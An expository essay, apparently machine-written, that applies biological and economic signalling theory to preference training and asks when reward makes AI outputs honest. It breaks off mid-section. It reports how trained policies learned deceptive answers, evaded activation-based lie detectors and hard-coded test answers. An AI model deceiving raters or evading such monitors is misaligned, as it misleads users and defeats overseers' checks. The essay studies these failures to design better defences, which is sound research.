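# Honest signalling theory and when training makes AI outputs honest

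## Signalling games, and training read as one

Signalling theory is about when one party can trust another's messages if the other could gain by misleading. Biologists apply it to the peacock's train, the dances of birds of paradise and the begging of chicks. Parents give more food to chicks that beg harder, so a chick that is not very hungry could get extra food by begging hard. If all chicks did so, parents would have no reason to heed begging. Economists apply the theory to warranties and college degrees. A warranty is evidence of a product's quality because a firm with a shoddy product would lose money by offering one.

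Language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, raise the same problem because their developers train them partly on approval. A human rater or an automated judge scores what a model writes, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. An answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right. The concern here is outputs that mislead because misleading earned reward, whether or not the system intends anything.

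### A game in which lying pays

A signalling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows the state, a fact that matters to at least one of the players, and the receiver does not. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver sees it and takes an action. Each player then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action, and also on the signal when some signals cost more to send than others. The sender's strategy specifies which signal to send in each state, and the receiver's strategy specifies which action to take after each signal. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

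The payoffs in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, a paper on the information that animal signals carry, are a convenient example. The sender is a male, the state is his quality, and the receiver is a female who chooses whether to mate with him. The male's payoff comes first in each cell.

| State | She mates | She does not mate |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

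Every male benefits from mating, but the female benefits only if he is of high quality. In the paper, signalling "high quality" costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. When both signals are free, a low-quality male benefits from lying.

Suppose three males in ten are of high quality and all ten signal truthfully. A female who believes the signals mates with those three and refuses the other seven. Her average payoff is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, compared with 1 if she refuses everybody. The signals therefore pass the usual test of honesty, which is that they track the state well enough for the receiver to do better, on average, by heeding them than by ignoring them.

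But a low-quality male gets 1 if he tells the truth and 2 if he signals "high", so truthful signalling is not an equilibrium and some low-quality males will lie. If a fraction q of them do, a "high" signal comes from a high-quality male with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). The female gains by believing it only while that probability exceeds one half, so q must be below 3/7. Low-quality males still gain by lying up to that point, so lying spreads past it. Once they all lie, "high" carries no information. Mating with a male who signals it would earn her 0.6 on average, so she refuses everyone and all parties get 1. Compared with truthful signalling, each high-quality male drops from 2 to 1, the female's average drops from 1.3 to 1, and the low-quality males still get 1.

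Game theorists call such an outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. It can also occur when she accepts every male. If six in ten males had been of high quality, she would have mated with all of them, for an average of 1.2, and still ignored the signal.

Receivers tolerate more or less lying depending on the stakes. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, states the general rule that high rates of false signalling can be stable when ignoring a true signal is very harmful and responding to a false one does little harm. Alarm calls meet these conditions because running for cover needlessly is less harmful than missing a predator. When responding to a false signal is the more harmful mistake, receivers stop responding, senders no longer benefit from signalling,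 and the system collapses.

Yet signals are widespread, and receivers respond to them. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* calls this the honest signalling paradox. It asks why receivers should attend to signals that carry little reliable information, and why senders should keep producing costly displays if receivers detect and correct for the deception. Something must be missing from the payoff table above, and the competing views of honesty differ over what to add.

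One possible addition is to give the players identical interests, but this alone does not guarantee honesty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a game in which a sender sees one of two equally likely states, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns each player 0.5 on average. If the sender uses a different symbol for each state and the receiver acts on it, each earns 1, and neither has a reason to change strategy. But babbling is also an equilibrium, because a sender gains nothing by speaking clearly to a receiver who ignores every message.

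### Deception without intent

Students of animal behaviour found the everyday definition of deception, knowing the truth and intending to hide it, too narrow. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) points out that this definition implies that animals without the mental capacity for intentions cannot deceive, although deception seems to be widespread among animals. The paper reports an alternative from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that deception occurs when one animal systematically conveys misinformation to another and benefits at the other's expense.

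Accounts of this sort are called functional because they define deception by what a signal does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) brought one into AI research from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal communication. In the paper's version, a signal Y is deceptive when the receiver registers it and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is false. Withholding a signal can also count. The paper proposed measuring the sender's benefit by the system's training objective, such as higher reward. This is convenient because developers can read the reward from a log, whereas biologists have to infer evolutionary fitness.

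*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, adopts the functional approach and formalises it. A sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and takes an action. The signal is deceptive if the action gives the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief does not match the sender's own. The last condition fits the functional approach poorly, because anyone who applies it must first say what the sender believes, which is the sort of question the approach was meant to avoid. Elsewhere, the survey requires only that signals systematically induce false beliefs. It is easier to compare the receiver's belief with the facts, as Kenton and colleagues do.

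A signalling game can be analysed without assuming that the signaller intends anything. In the mating game, a low-quality male need not know that he is low-quality, or know anything about females. It is enough that males who signal "high" do better than those who do not, and that whatever produces the signal becomes more common as a result. Training works on a model's outputs in a similar way. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also gives a practical reason for leaving intent out. It adopts a functional account because researchers still cannot say whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

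A definition of deception that doesn't require intent could count every mistake as deception, which the benefit condition is meant to prevent. Language models often hallucinate, producing fabricated material such as references to papers that do not exist. Chen and colleagues treat an invented reference as an error when it arises from a gap in the model's information, even if it happens to please a user once. It becomes deception when the signal recurs reliably in similar contexts, grows more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, and changes what the receiver believes and does. An experimenter can check all three conditions without a theory of the model's mind.

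The definitions disagree on whether deception must harm the receiver. Skyrms requires harm, but Kenton and colleagues count even white lies as deceptive because they want to know about any untrue statement, including one that helps the receiver. Skyrms's condition is more useful for the puzzle of the mating game, because a receiver who loses nothing by believing a signal has no reason to stop believing it. Under this condition, deception in the functional sense is misleading signalling that persists because it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

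### How training on preferences works

The best-known way of training a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers begin with a model that has learned to follow instructions from about ten thousand written examples. They then carry out three steps.

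1. People compare outputs. For a given prompt the model produces two or more answers, and a rater marks which is better.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model, adapted to output a single number for any answer. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores come out at even odds; a lead of one point means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. Fitting consists of adjusting the scores until these probabilities agree with the recorded choices as well as they can.
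3. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model under adjustment the policy: a rule that turns prompts into outputs.

InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last operation.

The reward model is only a proxy for what raters prefer, and a policy can exploit the regions where it is inaccurate, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is

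E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average score of the policy's outputs, π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over possible outputs: it is zero when they agree and grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that the starting model seldom produced. The number β sets the price of moving away. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

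Suppose that on some question the starting model gives a candid, hedged answer nine times in ten and a confident wrong one once in ten, and that the reward model scores the candid answer 1 and the confident one 2. The policy that maximises the expression above multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the two sum to one. The confident wrong answer then rises from 10 per cent of outputs to 23 per cent with β at 1, and to 86 per cent with β at 0.25. The penalty limits the size of this increase, but the scores determine its direction, so the wrong answer becomes more common at every finite value of β.

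Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert says leading models go through many rounds of training, and that preference training is one stage among several, mainly affecting style and qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers also use AI judges in place of some human raters, and for tasks such as mathematics they use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Training still involves scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the model in response.

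### The mapping, and where it is loose

Set beside the game, preference training lines up like this.

| Signalling game | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Sender | The policy |
| State | The facts that decide whether an output is right |
| Signal | The output |
| Receiver | The evaluator: a rater, an AI judge or a reward model |
| Action | The score |
| Sender's payoff | Reward, less the KL penalty |
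| Equilibrium | A policy that further training no longer changes, with an evaluator that has no reason to score differently |

When a user asks a model for code, the state is whether the code works, and the signal is the code together with the model's account of it. If the evaluator runs no tests and gives working and broken programs the same score whenever the model describes them as finished, the payoffs have the same shape as the male's in the mating game, because the sender gains as much from passing for good whether or not it is good. The KL penalty adds a kind of signalling cost, but it penalizes outputs that the starting model was unlikely to write, so a false sentence that the starting model already wrote freely incurs almost no penalty.

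The correspondence is loose in two places. The first is the evaluator's freedom to respond. The female in the mating game stops listening when too many males lie, but a reward model that developers have frozen for a training run keeps rewarding whatever it rewarded at the start. Garrido-Merchán therefore reads RLHF as a commitment game, in which a designer first fixes the reward model and the penalty, and the policy optimiser then finds the best reply. On this reading, reward hacking (collecting reward through a flaw in the scoring) is to be expected, like a contractor making the most of a badly written contract.

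Researchers have modelled both extremes. In the experiments in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one language model learns to persuade another whose parameters stay fixed, so the receiver is in effect part of the environment. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) instead assumes a sender that learns by trial and error and a rational receiver who knows the sender's current policy in every period and takes it into account. Commercial practice probably falls between the two, since developers can collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model between rounds, but the reward model stays fixed within each round.

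The analogy between the game and training is also loose about who the receiver is. In the game, one party reads the signal, acts on it and bears the result, whereas in training a rater scores the answer and the end user relies on it months later. A rater who approves a wrong answer about a drug dose suffers nothing from it. It is also not settled whom raters stand in for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements may play: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the system designers' own judgement of what outputs should be, so a policy that learns to satisfy the raters has learned to satisfy the designers, whose wishes may not match the user's.

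### Six views of what keeps outputs honest

With these reservations, the puzzle of the mating game becomes an experimental question about which measurable features of a training setup predict honest outputs. An experimenter can keep the model and the task fixed, vary one feature, and count how often the outputs lead a receiver to a false conclusion that the reward favoured. Six views differ on which features predict honesty.

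- Honesty lasts when lying costs more than it earns, an idea with roots in the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle (that signals are reliable because they are costly to produce), so the feature to measure is what a false output stands to lose in reward.
- Messages that cost nothing, which game theorists call cheap talk, are as honest as the sender's and receiver's interests are shared, so what counts is the distance between what the reward favours and what the receiver needs.
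- Honesty comes from claims that the receiver can check, although *Verification Required* (2026) reports that when a language model could only disclose or withhold verifiable facts, fabrication largely gave way to selective omission.
- Competition for approval keeps informed senders honest, provided that rivals know enough to expose one another and gain by doing so.
- A minority of signals stays deceptive even in a stable system, so the thing to predict is a rate of deception, and a rate of zero is the wrong thing to expect.
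- Training need not follow signalling theory at all, because a model's honesty may depend on its training data, or on how it generalises from them, more than on any payoff in the game.

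## First view: honesty lasts when lying costs more than it earns

In the mating game, a low-quality male gets 2 points if he signals "high" and 1 if he tells the truth. If the false signal cost him more than the one point he gains, he would be better off honest. The view that honesty depends on the cost of lying starts from this comparison. Its best-known version, the handicap principle, adds that honest signals must be costly to send too, and most of the dispute since the 1970s has been about that claim.

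### Zahavi, Spence and Grafen

Zahavi wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seem to burden a bird that has to escape predators. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) suggested that such traits do reduce survival, and that choosy mates benefit from attending to them for that reason. A male that survives with a large ornament has shown that he can bear the burden, so the ornament's size indicates his quality. Zahavi later claimed that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste. He argued without a mathematical model, and many biologists were sceptical until one appeared in 1990.

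Economists already had a model of a similar problem. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not change what either group produces, but it costs the less productive workers more in money, time and effort. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

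Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker will then get either exactly y* or none. Getting y* raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so they get none if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive worker y*/2, so they get y* if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely, and what the employer learns after hiring them matches the belief that set the wages. Nobody has to think of education as a signal, because workers can decide by comparing the wage gain with the cost.

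A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it uses up more of the productive workers' resources. If each group makes up half the population, every worker would prefer a market without signalling, in which the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5. So Spence did not see the expense itself as a benefit. His critical assumption was that education costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing.

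The biologist Alan Grafen, in *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990), gave Zahavi's idea its mathematical form. In his model a male has a quality q between 0.2 and 0.8 and chooses a signal of strength s. A female responds with some inclination to mate, r, and she does best when r equals q. The male's payoff is

r^0.3 × q^s

The first factor is the male's mating success and the second is his survival. Each unit of signal multiplies survival by q, so one unit leaves the best male with 80 per cent of his survival and the worst with 20 per cent.

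Grafen assumed that the worst males do not signal at all. The best male then signals at a strength of about 0.59 in the honest equilibrium, which reduces his survival by 12 per cent. If the worst male copied that signal, his mating success would rise by about half, but his survival would drop by 61 per cent and his payoff by 42 per cent.

Grafen claimed, based on this model, that an honest equilibrium exists wherever the handicap principle's conditions hold, and that every signalling equilibrium satisfies those conditions. He concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap. Many biologists took this to vindicate Zahavi.

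### What an honest sender has to pay

Let V be what a sender gains from being believed, and let the cost of a signal be what the sender loses by sending it instead of staying silent. Signals separate true senders from false ones when they cost false senders more than V and true senders less than V. In Spence's market, V is the wage difference of 1, and the signal costs false senders y* and true senders y*/2.

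With V at 10, some possible costs work out as follows.

| Cost to a true signaller | Cost to a false signaller | Net gain if true | Net gain if false | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | Only true senders |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only true senders |
| −3 | 12 | 13 | −2 | Only true senders |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Everyone |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | No one |

A negative cost means the sender would benefit from the signal even if nobody responded, as a bird might if singing were good for it in some other way. The receiver learns as much when the signal costs the honest sender nothing as when it costs 4. The signal stays honest because it would cost a cheat 12. The most costly signal in the table, which costs everybody 12, is useless because no one sends it.

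Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, made this case against the handicap principle. In their simplest example, animals can signal any quality up to their own without losing fitness, but die if they signal a higher one. All of them signal their true quality, so none loses any fitness.

Costs in nature rarely jump from zero to death, so Lachmann and colleagues asked whether a smooth cost curve could have the same effect. For signals to stay honest, a slight exaggeration of the truthful signal must add as much to a sender's costs as to its benefits, which fixes the slope of the cost curve at that signal. An honest sender's total cost depends on the slope everywhere below that point, and the curve can be almost flat there before turning up sharply. For Grafen's model, they constructed a curve on which an honest male loses at most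 about 1 per cent of his fitness. Because honesty depends on the slope at the truthful signal, biologists can learn very little about why animals are honest by measuring the total costs that honest animals bear.

Begging chicks show the difference between a signal's marginal cost and its total cost. In a 1991 model by the biologist H. C. J. Godfray, a chick of quality q that receives r units of food gains 1 − e^(−rq), and each unit reduces its parent's later offspring by 0.08. The chick values a future sibling half as much as itself, so it minds that loss less than the parent does. For a chick with q = 1, the parent does best to give about 2.5 units, but the chick would prefer about 3.2. At 2.5 units, more food is still worth 0.04 per unit to the chick, after allowing for its siblings. To keep the chick honest, asking for more must therefore cost it 0.04 per additional unit at that point.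 The calculation does not determine the total cost of asking for 2.5 units.

### The general result

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out every cost curve that would make signalling honest in games of this kind. They write a sender's fitness as B + T, where B is the benefit of receiving an amount z of some resource, and T is whatever asking for that amount adds or takes away. They call T a trade-off function because it need not be a cost. If ẑ is the amount that is best for the receiver to give, honesty requires the sender's fitness to peak at ẑ. Its slope there must be zero and its curvature negative. Any T that meets these conditions has the form

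T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is any positive number. B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit. The term with B′ cancels the sender's wish for more than the receiver wants to give. The squared term makes ẑ a peak, since without it ẑ could be the bottom of a dip. Both terms vanish when the sender asks for exactly ẑ, which leaves D(q) as the price an honest sender pays. The conditions for honesty place no restriction on D(q).

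To illustrate this with Godfray's model, Számadó and colleagues tried four versions of D(q). In the first, the honest signal had no cost. In the second, it cost the chick as much as the food was worth, and in the third it gave the chick an equally large benefit. In the fourth, the cost rose and fell in waves as the chick's quality changed, a pattern no one would expect in a real nest. In all four, the chick did best by asking for the amount of food its parent wanted to give.

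Grafen's model is harder because mating success and survival multiply. If the signal already halves a male's survival, a further loss of survival takes less from his total fitness, so the slope that honesty requires depends on D(q). Lachmann and colleagues had found honest signals in this model that cost almost nothing. Számadó and colleagues found honest equilibria in which the signal costs the male nothing or even benefits him.

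Grafen and Godfray reached a different conclusion because they also assumed that stronger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and incur no cost. Every signal above the minimum then has to cost something. Penn and Számadó (2020), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept that the assumption about the lowest-quality senders may be realistic. They object that Grafen drew conclusions about how large the costs are from equations that predict how costs change with the signal. Their objection seems logically right to me, whatever biologists find about particular animals.

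Observations of animals also fit the handicap principle badly. Számadó and colleagues cite measurements showing that the peacock's train does not hinder movement, that males with longer trains take off faster, and that begging costs chicks much less than biologists often assume. These findings count against the claim that honest signals must be wasteful. They do not confirm the rival account, because it allows honest signals to have any cost. Testing that account requires making some senders exaggerate and measuring what they lose. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes that trade-offs explain both honest and dishonest signals. However, a population may not reach an honest equilibrium even if one exists. In computer simulations, *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) found that partly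 honest signalling was far more likely to evolve than handicaps.

### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a signalling game for money. A computer randomly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose a low- or high-intensity signal, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

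The experimenters separately varied the price of the high-intensity signal for high-quality senders and the extra cost of choosing it over the low-intensity signal. High-quality senders paid 100 forints for the high-intensity signal, paid nothing or received 100. The extra cost was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last arrangement meets the condition for separation, because 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500. Under the handicap principle, honesty should instead depend on whether high-quality senders pay the 100 forints.

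The extra cost of switching signals affected reliability much more than the price did. That may be partly because the price varied by only 200 forints, while the extra cost varied by as much as 1,500. Better evidence that the absolute price is irrelevant comes from the condition in which high-quality senders received 100 forints for the high-intensity signal and low-quality senders faced the larger extra cost. Communication there was very honest, contrary to the handicap principle. But those high-quality senders would have received 300 forints for the low-intensity signal, so they still gave up 200 to be believed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the absolute price is irrelevant, but it did not include an honest signal that cost nothing relative to the alternative.

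### Why many honest signals are costly anyway

Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agree that costly dishonesty is enough to keep signals honest. They aim to explain, without assuming that selection favours waste, why costly ornaments are so often honest. In their model, a male divides his resources between his ornament and his survival, and his fitness is his mating success multiplied by his survival.

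Suppose a male's fitness is his survival multiplied by his mating success, and each unit he spends on survival or on his ornament adds one unit to the corresponding component. A male with a budget of 4 does best by spending 2 on each, for a fitness of 4. A male with a budget of 10 does best by spending 5 on each, for a fitness of 25. The size of the ornament therefore shows the size of the budget. If the poorer male spent 3 on his ornament and 1 on survival, his fitness would drop to 3. If the two components were added instead of multiplied, he would lose nothing, since 3 + 1 is the same as 2 + 2. An extra eyespot can use the same amount of material in every peacock and still be a greater sacrifice for a poor one, because it takes a larger share of his budget.

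Fromhage and Henshaw prove that larger ornaments indicate larger budgets as long as spending on survival does not bring increasing returns. This relationship can fail when a male has little chance of mating later. Food-deprived male sticklebacks become more brightly coloured, and fruit flies with parasites court more, presumably in a last effort to mate. The model also leaves out how females' preferences evolve. It is a good defence of the claim that honest ornaments will often be costly, but it does not show that they must be.

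Lachmann and colleagues also expect some honest signals to be costly. Godfray assumed that begging costs hungry and well-fed chicks the same, which is reasonable if the main cost is that the noise attracts predators. Under that assumption, honest begging has to be costly. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, confirm that the prediction of a single cost for honest begging depends on this assumption.

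Whether a signal is costly may depend on whether receivers can check it. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate fighting ability and take few resources to grow. A sparrow can test a rival's bib by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their ability. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before mating, because their effects appear later in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect costly signals where receivers cannot check the claim and their interests conflict with the signaller's.

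When receivers impose the cost, their mistakes can make honest signalling costly too. If sparrows sometimes misread bibs, for example, they will attack honest birds. When the cost comes from producing the signal, senders benefit from finding less costly ways to make the same signal, and a series of such discoveries can destabilise the system. Costs that receivers impose avoid this problem because senders cannot lower them.

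### Written effort as a signal

Generative AI is a discovery of this kind for writing. Suppose an interview is worth 10 to a job applicant, and a cover letter tailored to the job costs 4 in time and trouble for someone who knows the work and 12 for someone who has to fake an interest in it. An employer could then treat a well-tailored letter as evidence of a suitable applicant. If a language model can draft the letter for either applicant at almost no cost, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by it.

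Suppose that in Spence's model eight workers in ten are less productive and the threshold y* is 1.2. With signalling, the productive workers get 1.4 after paying for their education and the others get 1. Without it, everyone gets the average wage of 1.2, so each productive worker loses 0.2 and each of the others gains 0.2.

The letters may not disappear, because Spence showed that a requirement can persist even when it conveys no information. If employers assume that anyone who omits a letter is the less productive type, leaving it out reduces an applicant's wage from 1.2 to 1. Everyone will send a letter as long as it costs less than 0.2, so employers will never see evidence against their assumption. An economist could test this account by comparing hiring before and after language models became common. Tailored letters should have become worse at predicting who does the job well, and employers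 who noticed should have stopped paying more for applicants who send them.

Language model outputs raise the same problem. A long, well-organised answer can look trustworthy because a person would have to work to write it. But the computation a language model uses depends mainly on how much text it generates, so a false paragraph takes about as much as a true one of the same length. The KL penalty does not reliably distinguish true paragraphs from false ones either. Length is therefore one of the signals that honest and dishonest senders can produce equally easily.

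Lachmann and colleagues explain why a cost per word cannot solve this. They imagine a man who asks a relative for food using only the words "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". The word "two" would have to be costly enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, but then it would be too costly for anyone who needs two apples. A cost that keeps requests honest has to depend on the whole sentence and on the facts. The length of an answer is only a cost per word, so it does not meet this condition.

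If raters prefer long answers, training can make length a requirement that, like the cover letter, carries no information. The policy then writes long answers whether or not it has good grounds for them, and a short candid answer scores worse. In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, the anthropologist Lee Cronk makes the related point that not all the costs people bear in signalling serve to ensure honesty.

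Visible reasoning, the steps a model writes out on the way to its answer, is a harder case because writing them may improve the answer. Spence noted that if education raises workers' productivity too much relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop being a signal. Similarly, reasoning could make a model's answers better on average without helping a reader tell which of them are honest.

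The steps a model shows are evidence of honesty when a false answer would have been harder to support. Suppose a model adds up a column of expenses and shows its working. A reader who checks every line can find the error behind a wrong total. If the reader checks only that there is a total and some working, a wrong total is no harder to present than a right one. Training has the same problem when the evaluator rewards the appearance of working, unless developers also penalise answers that turn out to be false.

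## Making lies costly in training: lie detectors and confessions

Developers can penalise a false answer only if they notice it. Expert raters notice more than ordinary raters but cost more, so developers would like software that picks out the answers worth an expert's time. One candidate is a lie detector, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an answer) and estimates the probability that the answer is a lie. Researchers have built very accurate ones. But training against a detector could teach a model to evade the detector instead of telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which of these happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

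### Rewards for truths, lies and detected lies

Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to generate about 65,000 examples. Each has background notes, a question that depends on them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, according to the notes, an entertainment app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users because of a faulty filter. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and adds that usage is up by 12 per cent. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the notes.

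Cundy and Gleave assumed two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive answer unless alerted to the lie, while expensive raters can recognise the lie and usually reject it. They fitted the detector to the 5 per cent of examples that had expensive labels. In the rest of the data, any answer the detector flagged went to an expensive rater. A fixed rule simulated both kinds of rater, so the training used no real person's preferences.

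The rule gives an undetected lie a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater then picks an undetected lie over the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5 per cent for the second figure, which does not follow from their rewards.)

They used these choices to train versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, and compared two methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes eight answers to each question, a reward model fitted to the choices scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This is on-policy because the policy learns from its own outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the chosen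 answer in each existing pair. It is off-policy because the policy is never scored on its own answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the trained policies' answers to new questions were deceptive, and it agreed with human judges 91 per cent of the time.

### Why the average lie is the wrong one to deter

Suppose the detector catches a share t of the lies. A lie then earns 2 with probability 1 − t and −1 with probability t, which averages to

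2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The truth always earns 1, so it should earn more than lying on average whenever t is above 1/3. Cundy and Gleave don't report this threshold, which follows from their rewards, but they do calculate that the average lie earns −0.4 when t is 80 per cent. By this calculation, even a mediocre detector would keep a model honest.

The results were very different. Under GRPO, over 85 per cent of answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 75 per cent of the lies. Cundy and Gleave variously put the turning point between 60 and 75 per cent, depending partly on the reward model, but even the lowest figure is far above a third. They also examined three policies closely, testing each on 100 questions. The average rewards in the table were calculated with the formula above.

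| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for those lies | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model gave deceptive answers to 22 per cent of the questions before any of this training.

The formula goes wrong because t is measured on the lies in the dataset, and the policy can tell different ones. Suppose the detector always catches one kind of lie, which makes up 70 per cent of the lies in the dataset, and never catches the rest. A policy that told both kinds in those proportions would earn −0.1 on average and would do better to tell the truth, but it could earn 2 every time by telling only the second kind. GRPO makes these lies easy to find. If the policy mixed both kinds in the same proportions and lied in all eight of its answers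 to a question, at least one lie would escape detection 94 per cent of the time, and training would reinforce it. Deterrence therefore has to work against the lie that the detector is least likely to catch. The cost condition of the first view must likewise hold for every false signal, since a single low-cost one gives the sender a reason to cheat.

Some of the GRPO policies learned to escape detection. The detector used in training almost always missed their lies, although it still scored many of those lies well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping some monitoring outside the training process to check whether a policy has adapted to the detector.

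DPO kept deceptive answers under 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. A DPO policy learns from one fixed pair of answers per question, so it gets no feedback on which of its own lies would have scored well. The policy's rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse. The drawback of DPO is that on-policy methods usually produce better models.

### What kept the honest policies honest

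Even with an accurate detector, an undetected lie still received twice the reward of a truthful answer. Cundy and Gleave think policies trained with GRPO stayed honest at high detection rates partly because successful lies were too rare for the reward model to learn to recognise them. In one version of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 55 per cent of undetected lies when the detector caught 70 per cent of all lies, and about 35 per cent when it caught 88 per cent. Over the same range, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90 per cent to 25 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recognition explains the whole drop. But when they gave the reward model better information about which lies had succeeded, the detector had to catch more lies before the policy became honest. So some of the honesty depended on the reward model failing to recognise successful lies,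 and a more accurate reward model could bring the lying back.

The KL penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, around 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, and the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, β had much less effect, and under DPO it had almost none. The KL penalty penalised lying here because the starting model seldom lied. Cundy and Gleave doubt that large developers could rely on it, since recent reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

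Developers have a financial reason to use detectors anyway. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and a developer can pay for 18,000 expert labels on 120,000 answers. If experts check answers at random, they find 15 per cent of the lies, and the average reward for a lie is about 1.5, which is more than for the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's calculation, the same number of labels is enough both to train a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and to have experts review every answer it flags. The average reward for a lie then falls to −0.4, provided the policy does not learn to evade the detector.

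These results all come from one dataset with simulated raters, in which bad answers differed from good ones only in being deceptive. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used a coding task in which models learn to cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. It again found policies that escaped the detector, and honest policies when both the KL penalty and the penalty for detection were high enough. It also found that a model's activations can drift during training until the detector no longer works, even when the reward doesn't depend on the detector. A detection rate measured before training may therefore no longer be accurate by the end.

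### When there is only one lie to tell

Deterrence works much better if the model cannot choose among many lies. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. A model that answers "buggy" must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. The program cannot check the answer "correct", because tests cannot prove that a function is right. The reward is therefore b for "correct", whether or not it is true, and r for "buggy" if the function fails on the given input.

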